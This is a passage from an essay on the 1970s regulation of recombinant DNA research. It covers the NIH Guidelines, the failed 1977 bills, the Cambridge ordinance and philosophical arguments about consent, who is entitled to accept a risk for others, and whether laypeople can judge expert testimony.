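The Guidelines did not bind private companies, but NIH expected laboratories it did not fund to adopt them. Fredrickson met company representatives in June 1976 and planned to ask scientific journals to have authors describe the containment they had used. That would put pressure on academics, who need to publish, but much less on companies that keep their results secret.

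In July, Senator Edward Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits of New York urged President Ford to extend the rules to all federal and private research. Ford sent out instructions in September, and a committee of federal agencies met for the first time on 4 November. The agencies that paid for research accepted the Guidelines within weeks, but industry and privately funded laboratories were still not covered.

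The regulators' lawyers looked for an existing law that would cover them, examining the statutes on workplace safety, toxic substances and the transport of hazardous materials, as well as the government's power to control communicable disease. They concluded that no law or combination of laws would clearly reach all the work, according to *Summary Statement* (Fredrickson, 1977), Fredrickson's testimony to Kennedy's subcommittee that April. The committee recommended a new law, under which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department, would license laboratories and register projects. It wanted the law to cover any production or use of recombinant DNA, because nobody could say exactly where research ended and manufacturing began.

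Maxine Singer, who also wanted a federal law, said in the March 1977 talk reprinted by the U.S. House of Representatives that NIH had no authority over privately funded work and that, "as a principal research sponsor", it was the wrong agency to enforce the rules there. David Clem had made much the same objection to her in Cambridge the summer before. Although she was speaking only about work that NIH did not fund, her reason seems to apply at least as well to NIH-funded work.

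### The bills of 1977 and the fight over preemption

Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas introduced the first bill in February 1977, and Representative Richard Ottinger of New York introduced a companion bill. Members of that Congress eventually submitted twelve bills. On 23 February NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. According to Fredrickson, an acrimonious forum at the National Academy of Sciences two weeks later ended their remaining indifference.

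Kennedy introduced the government's bill on 1 April and then rewrote it. His version moved regulation from NIH to a national commission on which scientists would be a minority. It also let states and cities keep stricter rules than the federal ones.

Whether local governments should be able to set stricter rules than the federal government was a question of preemption, the power of a higher level of government to override a lower one. A federal law that preempted local rules would set a maximum as well as a minimum, so Cambridge could no longer demand a weakened EK2 strain for every P3 experiment. Fredrickson, who wanted uniform rules, warned that the spread of local regulation threatened a "Balkanization" of the research.

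The better argument for letting federal rules override local ones is that a local ban mostly harms people who live elsewhere. If Cambridge had banned the experiments, its voters would have avoided a small risk, but patients in Ohio or Oregon might have lost a benefit without having any say. Much of the argument for preemption was instead about researchers' convenience, which is a poor reason to override a city council. The risk, however, was greatest near the laboratories, and a distant commission might care less about it than the neighbours did. Cambridge's actual ordinance was far from a ban. A federal law that let cities add precautions but not prohibit the work would have met much of both concerns, although lawyers would have kept arguing about when a precaution becomes a prohibition.

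Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. The American Society for Microbiology organised much of the campaign, and in June 1977 more than a hundred participants in that year's Gordon Conference signed a letter warning Congress about the damage legislation could do. Scientists also had new evidence from a meeting that month at Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists thought K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. In September Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill, citing new information about the risks.

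Falling estimates of the hazard probably mattered as much as the lobbying, and the two are hard to separate because the lobbyists supplied many of the estimates. Supporters of legislation disagreed about preemption and about who should regulate. A law also seemed less urgent because the federal research agencies already followed the Guidelines and, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), most companies complied voluntarily. In the end Joseph Califano, the HEW secretary, asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend the rules to companies, even though the government's lawyers had found those powers incomplete.

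Fredrickson's position is somewhat unclear. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes him as convinced that the research needed no new regulatory system beyond the RAC. Yet in April 1977 he asked the Senate for licences and registration, while warning that public control of science should go no further than safety clearly required. By 1979 he hoped nobody would revive the bills.

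Congress therefore never voted on whether the country should accept the risk. The best-known elected body to vote on the risk was the Cambridge city council, and its ordinance survived because no federal law overrode it. People who say that a national body should have decided have a good argument about who was affected, but Congress had the chance to decide and did not.

### Who sat on the national committees

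That left the RAC as the nearest thing to a national decision-maker, and its membership changed slowly.

| Date | Membership of the RAC |
|---|---|
| First meeting, 1975 | 13 members, 11 of whom had been at Asilomar |
| June 1976 | 16 members, with NIH officials as chairman and vice-chairman; one non-scientist |
| From January 1979 | More public members; the HEW secretary appoints them |
| November 1996 | 25 members; NIH proposes a cut to 15 |

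In 1976 the committee's only non-scientist was Emmette Redford, a professor of government at the University of Texas, and the committee itself had asked for someone like him. The scientists had differing views. Roy Curtiss, who had sent colleagues sixteen pages of worries in 1974, served with Waclaw Szybalski, who had voted against the Asilomar statement. Critics suggested a second committee for public policy, but Fredrickson replied that his advisory committee could do that job.

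In September 1978, Peter Libassi, HEW's chief lawyer, held a hearing on the revised Guidelines. Afterwards, HEW Secretary Joseph Califano brought more members of the public into the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) and merged the technical and policy reviews. One of the new members was Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge board. But the revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and lowered the containment for others, so non-scientists gained real influence only after the most uncertain period had passed.

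Eventually the committee mainly reviewed experiments that inserted genes into patients. NIH (1996) proposed to shrink the committee and end its approval of individual experiments of this kind.

Britain included workers earlier. In December 1976 Shirley Williams, the education and science secretary, told the House of Commons who would serve on the new Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, lists thirteen people, most of them senior scientists, with one member each from the drug company Beecham and the chemical company ICI. The list resembled Asilomar's more than Cambridge's, but Williams added that further members would represent the interests of employees. The government later gave seats to trade union nominees and to appointees representing the public interest. A union member could then ask about a containment plan on behalf of the technicians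 who would work under it.

The two countries' rules also differed in form. The American scientists wrote a detailed code that tried to classify experiments in advance, whereas the British set minimum rules and let them develop case by case, as judges develop the common law. Fredrickson noted that both systems relied on central interpretation. American researchers had preferred central interpretation because they did not want committees at their own universities second-guessing their experiments, but then complained about the delays in Bethesda.

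Britain could also reach private companies more easily. The group's task was to advise anyone doing genetic manipulation, whoever funded it, and from 1978 regulations under workplace safety law required them to notify the authorities of such work. The main attraction of the British model is that it gave the most exposed people a seat on the group while the danger was still uncertain. They were a minority, though, and the group's role was advisory. It is also unclear how well a union official can represent someone who lives near a laboratory but does not work in it.

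### The scientists who wanted fewer controls

James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen all voted against the final statement at Asilomar, for partly overlapping reasons. Fredrickson reports Lederberg's "grave concern" that the recommendations would become legislation. Later that year, Lederberg published an essay in which he asked whether fear would deprive people of the technique's benefits.

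Lederberg turned out to be largely right about the rigidity. Fredrickson admitted that the Guidelines needed revision within six months. The RAC started on it in January 1977 and presented a new text in September. After hearings, further expert meetings and a long review in the department, the new rules took effect in January 1979. By then the original Guidelines had been almost frozen for two and a half years, partly because NIH had not written in any procedure for changing them. Researchers meanwhile had to get NIH's approval before altering a project under way. Lederberg was wrong about the legislation, at least at the national level, although he might have answered that it failed only because scientists fought it.

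Watson came to regret signing the Berg letter, and in a 1977 article in *The New Republic* he dismissed the dangers as imaginary compared with those that laboratories already handled. In 1973, however, he had refused to accept that progress against cancer justified the deaths of a few bystanders. His estimate of the danger had changed, so his later position does not show that scientists may endanger people without asking them.

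Stanley Cohen made the most careful case for leaving research free, in *Science* in February 1977. He argued that the public had mistaken the scientists' precautions for evidence of a hazard, and that critics were asking for proof that nothing would ever go wrong, which no experimenter could provide. He also rejected the idea that evolution had arranged genes wisely and biologists should leave them alone, since evolution had also produced plague and smallpox.

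The point about precautions is fair. Bob Neer, the Cambridge resident, had noticed his neighbours drawing this inference from the scientists' willingness to wait. Singer conceded in 1977 that the colleagues who predicted "uncontainable and irrational public responses" had been correct, but she thought other considerations had mattered more, chiefly the duty not to knowingly harm others during an experiment. It is hard to see how the scientists could have avoided the problem honestly, since keeping quiet about a possible danger because people might overreact means making the decision for them.

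### Freedom of inquiry and the bystander

These complaints rested on a belief in scientific autonomy. Fredrickson describes how American academics took federal money after the Second World War with some fear of government interference, then relaxed when they found that other scientists would judge their proposals. By the 1970s many saw regulating themselves as a right. A government can violate freedom of inquiry just by forbidding the experiments that would answer an awkward question.

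Carl Cohen, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, asked people who wanted to stop recombinant DNA research to state their principle and apply it to all research. His paper, "When May Research Be Stopped?", appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1977. A principle that scientists should not seek knowledge someone might misuse would rule out most of chemistry and a good deal of medicine. A principle about dangers in the experiment itself is more plausible, because some experiments are too dangerous to perform. But Carl Cohen thought that any reasonable version would have to weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit, and that recombinant DNA research would pass that test.

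His argument works well against Erwin Chargaff's wish to leave certain knowledge alone, and against people who objected to the 1975 experiments because they might lead to the redesign of human beings. It is weaker against the neighbours, who could accept his principle and still ask who should do the weighing.

Stephen Stich, another philosopher, examined the appeal to free inquiry in "The Recombinant DNA Debate" (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 1978). He pointed out that hardly anyone believes in an unlimited freedom to experiment, since hardly anyone would let a researcher gravely harm people who had not agreed to take part. The dispute is therefore about where the limits lie. He was just as critical of the claim that research must stop if nobody can rule out a catastrophe. Nobody can rule one out for many ordinary activities either, so such a rule would forbid far more than its supporters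 want. Alfred Vellucci had in effect proposed this rule when he asked for a 100 per cent guarantee.

Medical research was already regulated roughly along the line that Stich's argument suggests. A doctor may investigate any disease and publish what she finds, but since 1966 she has needed a board's approval before using NIH money to experiment on patients. Few researchers think this has destroyed medical science. Unlike patients, the neighbours of a P3 laboratory were not the subjects of an experiment, and their risk was much smaller. The smaller risk is a reason for lighter rules, but it does not make growing a possibly dangerous bacterium an exercise of free thought.

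Defenders of free inquiry reasonably reply that officials can use safety as a pretext. If the only way to study a gene is to clone it, a rule that makes cloning impossible also stops the study. The 1976 rules for primate DNA came close to doing this, and Fredrickson acknowledged that requiring an EK3 strain, when none existed, amounted to a moratorium. The best protection against pretext is to make regulators state the hazard, publish their reasons and loosen the rules when the evidence changes. NIH did well at stating the hazard and publishing its reasons, but it was slow to loosen the rules.

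On this view, freedom of inquiry requires anyone who restricts an experiment to have some evidence that it is dangerous. In 1975 that evidence was much better for antibiotic resistance and toxin genes than for most other experiments, so a biologist who wanted to put those genes into new bacteria had little reason to object to limits. The case for restricting work on frog DNA was weak, and the dissenters at Asilomar had a reasonable objection to it.

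## Whether anyone could accept the risk for others

Containment made the experiments safer, but NIH expected some barriers to fail, so under any version of the rules some people outside the laboratories ran a small risk that nobody could measure. A biologist can accept that risk for herself, but it is much less clear that a conference or a city council can accept it for other people.

Philosophers disagree about what could give anyone the right to accept a risk for others. Some require the consent of each person exposed, and some think everyone affected by a decision should have influence over it. A more traditional view is that an elected government may accept risks for the people it governs.

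### Consent from each person

MacLean (2012) points out in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* that consent separates employment from servitude and surgery from assault. He thinks activities that put other people at risk of harm or death also require consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because her colleagues consider the risk acceptable. By the same reasoning, biologists at a meeting could not expose a family in Cambridge to a new bacterium just because they judged it safe enough.

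Asilomar fails this test because nobody asked the family. Cambridge fails it too, because although the council voted unanimously, people who had spent the autumn campaigning against the research ran the same risk as their neighbours who supported it.

A city cannot collect 100,000 signatures for every new laboratory. MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, accepted that actual consent is impossible when a decision affects large numbers of people, and he looked for substitutes, such as what a reasonable person would agree to. He described three models of consent and found that the more a model could justify, the more controversial it was. For example, someone who reads about a P3 laboratory and stays in Cambridge has perhaps agreed to it in a weak sense, though moving is expensive. But the scientists at Asilomar could have claimed, without asking any residents, that any reasonable resident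 would agree.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a moral right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, but argues that consent cannot be the only justification for overriding it. Otherwise, anyone could stop a stranger from driving through town or heating a house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates".

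Benefits to other people cannot be enough to justify putting someone at risk, since that would allow one person to suffer for another's gain. Francis Black's remark about five or ten deaths in the search for a cancer cure is open to this objection. But if only benefits to the exposed person counted, almost all technology would have to stop. A stranger's driving, for example, puts pedestrians at risk without benefiting them.

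Hansson's solution is to let people exchange risks. One driver puts up with another's driving and gets to drive in return. The risks and benefits exchanged need not be the same. A woman may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while someone far away lives near the factory that makes what she does use. He adds a condition of fairness because a society could otherwise give all its dangerous jobs to one class of workers and leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside that society. Other people may therefore expose someone to a risk only if she gains from the whole arrangement and gets a fair share of what it produces.

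Hansson's rule is the most workable version of the consent principle, and recombinant DNA research could probably have satisfied it. A Cambridge resident who put up with a P3 laboratory might later take a medicine developed in another city. But the rule leaves open who judges whether the exchange is fair. The scientists at Asilomar never discussed that, and the Cambridge board's instructions did not mention benefits.

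### Influence for everyone affected

Democratic theorists can draw on the principle that anyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces this principle to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but saw that it had odd consequences. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should take part in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

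Robert Goodin, another political theorist, accepts consequences of this kind. In 2007 he argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Goodin (2024) explains in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* why local electorates once made sense. People who live near one another usually deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty than strangers do. Where people lived was therefore a convenient proxy for how closely they dealt with each other, but Goodin thinks it has become a poor one now that people affect each other across great distances.

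His argument applies rather well to bacteria. Living near a laboratory is a good proxy for exposure if the organism dies in the sewer, but not if it can live in the human bowel, because travelers could carry it elsewhere.

Donald Michael of the University of Michigan had applied much the same reasoning to recombinant DNA during the controversy. In *Who Decides Who Decides?*, Michael (1977) thought the proper pool of decision-makers seemed to include the whole world and future generations, because nobody could predict how far the consequences would spread. No institution could consult all of them. He considered the scientists' examination of the risks during their moratorium "as close to world-scale participation as we've come", and otherwise fell back on having the nation decide, which he thought better than leaving the decision to the area around a laboratory.

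Michael's praise is the best defense of Asilomar's standing, but it is weaker than it looks because the participants from abroad, about a third of the total, came as scientists. A French molecular biologist could not speak for a French farmer, just as an American one could not speak for a janitor at Harvard.

By the affected-interests principle, Cambridge did better by its own residents than Asilomar had, but it did almost nothing for anyone else. This may be less serious than it sounds, because people can have influence without a vote. Fung and Gray also count speaking at a council meeting, writing an article, and rules that require officials to review how their decisions affect people. NIH's February 1976 hearing and its environmental study gave distant people some of this weaker kind of influence.

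### Authorisation by an elected government

The familiar democratic answer is that a government may impose a risk on people who object to it if they had a part in choosing that government and can vote it out. Fung and Gray describe a tradition going back to Locke and Rousseau in which political rights justify a government's power to command its citizens. Senator Kennedy assumed something like this when he complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. The scientists at Asilomar had no authorisation from voters. NIH had some, because its director answered to elected officials, but Congress had funded the agency for medical research without considering this hazard. The Cambridge council had the most direct authorisation, but its members had won their seats before the dispute reached the city, so voters could judge the decision only afterwards.

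The principle that everyone subject to a law should have a vote on it usually gives the vote to those who must obey the law, who are often different people from those it affects. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct this principle, find serious difficulties even in its best form, and suggest treating it as one part of the affected-interests principle. In Cambridge, for example, a biologist who commuted to MIT from Boston had to obey the ordinance but could not vote for the council. A retired Cambridge resident could vote, although the ordinance required nothing of her and her interest was in what might come out of the laboratory.

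There must also be limits on what a government can authorise. A council could not properly approve an experiment likely to kill everyone on one street, however large the majority. Stephen Stich's point about the limits of free inquiry seems to apply to councils as well as researchers. It is more plausible that a council can authorise risks that are small and widely shared, but in 1976 nobody could be certain that this one was small.

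### Counting the people who might be exposed

How well any public body represented the people at risk depended on how far an escaped organism would have travelled. The 1970 census counted about 100,000 people in Cambridge, 2.75 million in the Boston metropolitan area and 203 million in the United States. The world's population in the mid-1970s was about four billion.

| Area the organism reaches | People exposed | Share living in Cambridge | Share living in the United States |
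|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge only | 100,000 | All | All |
| Greater Boston | 2.75 million | Under 4 per cent | All |
| The United States | 203 million | 0.05 per cent | All |
| The world | 4 billion | 0.0025 per cent | About 5 per cent |

If the organism stayed in Cambridge, the city council represented nearly everyone exposed. If it spread through greater Boston, the council represented a few per cent of them, and if it spread around the world, even Congress represented only about one person in twenty. The table has no column for Asilomar because its 134 participants, not counting the press, represented nobody.

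The rows of the table are not equally likely. Suppose, for illustration, that out of every hundred escapes, ninety stay in Cambridge, nine spread through greater Boston and one goes around the world. A Cambridge resident is then exposed a hundred times, someone in a Boston suburb ten times and someone in Ohio once, so the Cambridge resident has a hundred times as much reason as the Ohioan to want a say. But the rest of the world has so many people that Cambridge residents bear only about a quarter of one per cent of the total exposure. They would bear most of it if fewer than one escape in 40,000 went around the world and the others stayed in the city.

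The example shows that the dispute over K-12 was about who was entitled to accept the risk as well as about safety. People who thought the strain could not spread had good reason to regard the laboratories as a local matter, while people who feared an epidemic had equally good reason to deny that Cambridge could accept the risk by itself.

Giving the most exposed people extra votes would not stop them from being outvoted. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each person's vote by how much a decision affects her interests. On the invented figures, a Cambridge resident would get a hundred votes to the Ohioan's one, and the city would still lose by about 400 to 1. Angell and Huseby also consider a scheme from Goodin and Tanasoca in which everyone has the same total voting power and can divide it among decisions as she likes. A worried neighbour could then use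 much of hers on the laboratory, but so could a patient hoping for a treatment.

### Who ran the risk and who stood to gain

Counting only the people exposed to the risk leaves out patients, who might benefit from the research. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting everyone concerned by whether they run the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looking for troubling combinations. One person can have more than one role. Applied to recombinant DNA, his method gives roughly the following:

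| Group | Risk | Expected benefit | Part at Asilomar | Part in Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists doing the experiments | Highest | Knowledge, credit, careers | Made the decision | Gave evidence |
| Technicians and glassware washers | Highest | Wages | None | A vote for the council if they lived in the city |
| Other Cambridge residents | Some | Possible medicines | None | Elected the council; eight sat on the board |
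| People in nearby towns | Less, unless it spread | Possible medicines | None | None |
| Patients elsewhere | Very small, unless it spread | Greatest, if the medicines worked | None | None |

The biologists at Asilomar benefited from the research, faced its dangers and decided which risks to accept. That is fine for risks that fall only on themselves, but it is more troubling that the technicians shared the danger and had no say. Cambridge separated these roles much better, but the people with the most to gain from the research had no part in the decision, so a council could have banned it without answering to any of them.

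### One resident's refusal

Taken literally, the consent principle would give every Cambridge resident a veto. One frightened or stubborn person could have closed Harvard's laboratory and also stopped Jonathan King's work with cholera. Michael similarly worried that if a university gave up its right to decide, people could object to research in any field, including the social sciences, by claiming that it put them at "physical or emotional risk". He thought the consequences might be as bad as the ones people feared from recombinant DNA. He still concluded that universities had to find new ways of reconciling participation with free inquiry, because challenges to their authority were growing.

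An objector can have a claim to reasons, and to precautions that meet her particular worry, without having a veto. The extra EK2 requirement in Cambridge partly met that claim for people who did not trust a P3 room. But such precautions may not protect her in particular. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, objects to setting acceptable risk by reference to the average person, since children, the elderly and people with allergies may face much more risk than the average. People taking antibiotics were a clear example. The advice that Maxine Singer passed on could keep a technician on these drugs out of the laboratory, but a neighbour taking them would not have known when to stay away, or from what.

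### Technicians and the limits of a signature

Laboratory workers are few enough that an employer can ask each one for consent, but Shrader-Frechette explains why consent to dangerous work is hard to establish. Economists assume that dangerous jobs pay more and that workers who take them have accepted the danger. But people with good educations and other job offers, who are best able to give informed consent, tend to turn such jobs down, and those who take them are mostly poorer or less educated. Her main example is coal mining in Appalachia, where absentee companies controlled 80 per cent of the land and mineral rights and the only jobs, so a miner had to work underground or leave home. She compares the miners to prisoners, on whom medical experiments are banned because they may agree in the hope of early release.

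A glassware washer at Harvard had more choices than an Appalachian miner because Boston had other employers, but the NIH Guidelines entitled her only to a warning. Cambridge added seats for technicians on the biohazard committees and, according to the National Library of Medicine, specific safety training. These measures gave workers information and a voice, but a right to refuse particular experiments without losing the job would have come closer to consent. No contract with the washer could cover her children, who could have been exposed through a shared bathroom and weren't paid for the risk.

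The same problem affects whole towns. Some Boston critics wanted the research moved to a few maximum-containment laboratories in sparsely populated areas, which would have put far fewer people at risk. But Shrader-Frechette observes that the communities most likely to accept a dangerous facility are those that need the jobs or taxes and know least about the hazard. Cambridge was close to the opposite, with many scientists who could explain the danger and others who could dispute the explanation, so its agreement is more credible than a poor rural town's would have been.

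### Neighbouring towns

Neither Somerville, which borders Cambridge, nor Boston had a say in the council's vote. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) mentions a similar complaint about a vote in Stockholm, where many people said that suburban commuters who regularly travelled into the centre should also have had a vote. Cambridge also left its neighbours out of the question it put to its board, which was about public health "within the City".

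Leaving Somerville out probably did it no harm. A strain that dies before it leaves a Cambridge sewer never reaches Somerville, so the neighbours benefited from every precaution the city added without paying for it. Their interests would have diverged if Cambridge had been willing to accept more danger than its neighbours would, perhaps for the sake of university jobs. Goodin suggests giving outsiders a vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, as federal systems already do. Massachusetts had a simpler remedy in its state legislature, which represented all of greater Boston. Neither remedy would have helped if the organism had spread further.

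### People not yet born, and patients who could not wait

Future people cannot consent to a risk or elect anyone to decide on it for them. The living can at least consider which mistakes would be permanent. If biologists had paused for a few years and the research then turned out to be safe, someone born in 2000 would have lost very little, since the medicines it led to would probably have arrived before she needed them. If they had gone ahead and an engineered organism had established itself in the human gut, she would have had to live with it. This difference supports a pause to learn more, which both the scientists and the city imposed. It does not support a permanent ban, which would have deprived her of the medicines.

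Delay could be the worse outcome for a person who was already ill. Critics pointed out that most people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cattle, but that did not help the few who had severe allergic reactions to it, or patients whose diseases had no treatment.

Daniel Callahan, who directed the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, told the National Academy forum of March 1977 that the research was desirable but "by no means" morally obligatory. If he was right, a scientist who chose other work wronged nobody. But a ban stops willing scientists from helping people who want the help. A council may have good reason to impose a ban when the danger is serious, but it then owes the patients an explanation, wherever they live. Cambridge never had to give one because it allowed the research to go ahead.

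### Consulting people and getting their agreement

Requiring people's agreement gives them the power to stop a plan, which a duty to consult them does not. A hospital with a duty to consult its neighbours about a new car park must listen while their views can still make a difference, and must answer them, but it may build the car park anyway. A surgeon who wants to remove a kidney needs the patient's agreement and cannot go ahead if the patient refuses.

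The scientists who raised the alarm had neither duty in mind at first. In a talk reprinted by the U.S. House of Representatives, Singer recalled telling scientists at the 1973 Gordon Conference that they were responsible for the safety of their co-workers and laboratory staff as well as the public. That is a duty to protect people, and someone can carry it out without speaking to them. NIH's 1976 hearing was consultation, because Fredrickson listened to objections and published his answers but could still issue the rules whatever anyone said.

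The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board also consulted experts thoroughly. The city invited residents to send in questions and opinions too, though how many did so is unclear. But the board was advisory and could not agree to the risk on the city's behalf. *One city's concern*, a newspaper report of February 1977, described the board's task as making recommendations "on behalf of the people of the city", which is accurate if recommending is not taken to mean accepting. The agreement came from the elected council, which could have refused and kept the P3 laboratories closed. The board's own standard was that informed citizens must be willing to accept the risk, and the board could help the city meet that standard but could not meet it alone.

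Requiring agreement from everyone the research might conceivably have affected would have ended it, and the same rule would end most other research. It was reasonable to ask more on behalf of people who were much more exposed than others. The nearest residents had a good claim that the work should not start unless their representatives agreed. People further away, whose individual risk was far smaller, had a claim to be heard and to have their interests considered. The City of Cambridge allowed for this to some extent, since its instructions let the board receive opinions from "other interested people" as well as from citizens. Someone in Somerville could have written in, but the instructions did not require the board to seek opinions from people outside the city.

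## Whether laypeople could judge the science

Many biologists doubted that a city councillor or a hospital secretary could tell a sensible precaution from a useless one. If they were right, that is a reason not to leave the decision to Cambridge, because people who cannot follow the evidence may accept a serious danger or forbid a harmless experiment. Arguments about lay competence usually rest on impressions, but the Cambridge board's recommendations are better evidence. The council made them law, and that law can be compared with the rules that specialists had written less than eight months earlier.

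### The ordinance beside the NIH Guidelines

The council passed Ordinance No. 874 on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. It had already voted down a total ban, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Alfred Vellucci, who had proposed the ban, voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition to it.

Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH Guidelines mandatory throughout the city and added further rules.

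| Subject | NIH Guidelines, June 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, February 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | NIH's own laboratories and researchers it funds | Everyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city |
| *E. coli* strain for P3 work | EK2 for many experiments, EK1 for some | EK2 for all |
| Work needing more than P3 with EK2 | Allowed, in P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3 | Banned |
| Purity of the host strain | The project head's responsibility | The institution must screen for it |
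| Antibiotic resistance | Limits on adding resistance genes | Also a test of the new organisms against commonly used drugs |
| Workers' gut bacteria | No rule; NIH was looking into long-term surveillance | The institution must try in good faith to monitor them |
| Illness among workers | Report serious or extended illness to NIH and the institution's committee | Investigate unusual illness and report it to the city's health commissioner |
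| Institution's biohazards committee | Members from several disciplines | Also technicians and at least one unaffiliated community member, approved by the city's Health Policy Board |
| Safety manual | For P4 laboratories | For all levels, with review by the city |
| Insects and rodents | Control measures | P2 and P3 premises effectively free of them |
| Lowering containment later | NIH decides | The city's committee must also approve |
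| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure |

Cambridge's rule requiring weakened EK2 strains for all P3 work made the largest biological difference. NIH let researchers trade physical and biological containment against each other. To clone DNA from a bacterium that does not normally exchange genes with *E. coli*, a researcher could use either the ordinary K-12 strain in a P3 laboratory or a weakened strain in a P2 laboratory. Cambridge required the weakened strain in P3 laboratories too. That makes sense for neighbors, who cannot check how the laboratory's staff behave. It also restricted researchers fairly little, since they could still do the same experiment with the weakened strain at P2.

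The rule had a flaw that a specialist might have caught. EK levels applied only to *E. coli*, but NIH also allowed some P3 work without bacteria, such as using polyoma, a mouse virus, to carry genes into cultured mouse cells. Read literally, the ordinance required these experiments to have an EK2 rating, which none of them could have.

The ban on anything above P3 with EK2 ruled out the most dangerous experiments that NIH allowed, including shotgun experiments with adult human DNA. This made little difference in 1977, because Harvard had proposed only a P3 laboratory and nobody had an EK3 strain. In September 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, as Stephen Hall recounts in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). The ban might have mattered then, but NIH's rules required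 P4 conditions for that work, so Harvard would have had to build a P4 laboratory even without the ban.

The tests for purity and drug resistance deal with failures that a weakened strain cannot prevent. If a hardier bacterium gets into the culture, it may pick up the plasmid and survive where the weakened one would have died. If someone falls ill, the doctor needs to know which antibiotics still work. Hospital laboratories ran resistance tests every day.

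Monitoring the workers' gut bacteria might show whether K-12 had passed a plasmid to them. The council knew the methods might not be good enough, so it asked institutions to do only what the available technology allowed. Microbiologists took the idea seriously. In 1977 V. Petrocheilou and Mark Richmond, of the University of Bristol in England, reported in the journal *Gene* that they had looked for K-12 and its plasmids in laboratory staff who worked with them and found no sign that either had established itself.

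Other additions let the city learn of problems inside the laboratories. Under the ordinance, the city's health commissioner would hear about unusual illnesses in the laboratories, and he was also the official most likely to hear if the same illness appeared nearby. The new Cambridge Biohazards Committee (CBC), which oversaw the research for the city, had to create a way for people inside the universities to report violations to it, so a technician who saw someone pour live cultures down a sink could complain to someone other than her employer.

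The community member served a similar purpose, since a committee of colleagues may hesitate to refuse one of its own. Some people had urged NIH to require certain kinds of members, but it only recommended that they come from a range of disciplines. Its revised Guidelines took effect in January 1979 and required at least a fifth of each committee to have no other connection with the institution. Health department officials as well as biologists shaped that revision, but it is still the clearest case of national rules catching up with Cambridge's.

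The National Library of Medicine lists safety training among the points on which Cambridge went beyond NIH. This overstates the difference, because NIH already told project heads to train their staff. Cambridge added a written manual for every level of containment, which the CBC would review. The rule about insects answered a complaint that residents could easily understand, since insects can leave a laboratory even when visitors are kept out. In the October 1976 debate printed by The Harvard Crimson, an opponent of the research described working in a fifty-year-old building infested with little red Egyptian ants that seemed impossible to eradicate.

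The ordinance also covered laboratories that took no NIH money, which the national rules did not. *The Cambridge Model* (Lipson 2003), an article by the city's director of environmental health, reports that people had raised this gap during the Cambridge debate. Maxine Singer, in the March 1977 talk that the U.S. House of Representatives reprinted, called the threat of losing research support "a powerful sanction". For Harvard, losing that support was certainly a heavier penalty than a fine of $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. The health commissioner's power to close the laboratory was a more serious threat.

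The Harvard Crimson reported that the fiercest argument at the council's meeting was about who would pay for the CBC. Vellucci thought Harvard and MIT should, and estimated the cost at $11,000 to $24,000 a year. Francis Duehay, another councillor, suggested that institutions would have a conflict of interest if they paid for their own regulation, an objection that required no knowledge of biology.

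Specialists' opinions of the rules as a whole are harder to find, because they talked mostly about their relief. Time called the city's standards "only slightly more strict" than NIH's and reported that most scientists had feared a patchwork of crippling local restrictions. Singer counted the council among the public bodies that had endorsed the Guidelines.

### How the board reached its view

The members concentrated on what would happen if a strain was impure, a worker fell ill or a laboratory broke the rules. Except at the top of the scale, they kept NIH's assignment of experiments to containment levels, so they never decided for themselves whether frog DNA belonged in P2 or P3.

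The board also had to decide how much safety was enough. It wrote in its report that nobody could expect absolute assurance, and that the question was how much assurance would satisfy citizens with no special interest in promoting the research. Sheldon Krimsky, the board member who became its main historian, argued that laypeople could learn to separate disputes about facts from disputes about acceptable risk. A nurse or a structural engineer may judge what risk is acceptable as well as a molecular biologist can.

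The board still had to choose between experts who contradicted each other on the facts. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes five ways a novice can do this. She can compare the experts' arguments, find out how many others agree with each, check their credentials, look for interests that might bias them and examine how often they have been right before. In Cambridge, credentials did not help much, because there were Nobel laureates on both sides. Track records helped little, because the technique was about three years old. More experts supported the research than opposed it, but many of the supporters wanted to do it themselves. The members therefore had to rely mostly on the arguments, and the mock trial of 23 November 1976 let them hear each side answer the other.

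Craig Waddell, a scholar of rhetoric, studied the board's hearings and interviewed participants. In articles from 1989 and 1990, he argued that the members had responded to emotional appeals and to how trustworthy each speaker seemed, as well as to evidence. He did not consider this a failure. Sympathy for a sick child is relevant to whether a treatment is worth some risk, and a witness who admits what he does not know gives listeners a reason to believe the rest of his testimony. But a confident or likeable speaker can be wrong, and listeners without scientific training are less able to notice.

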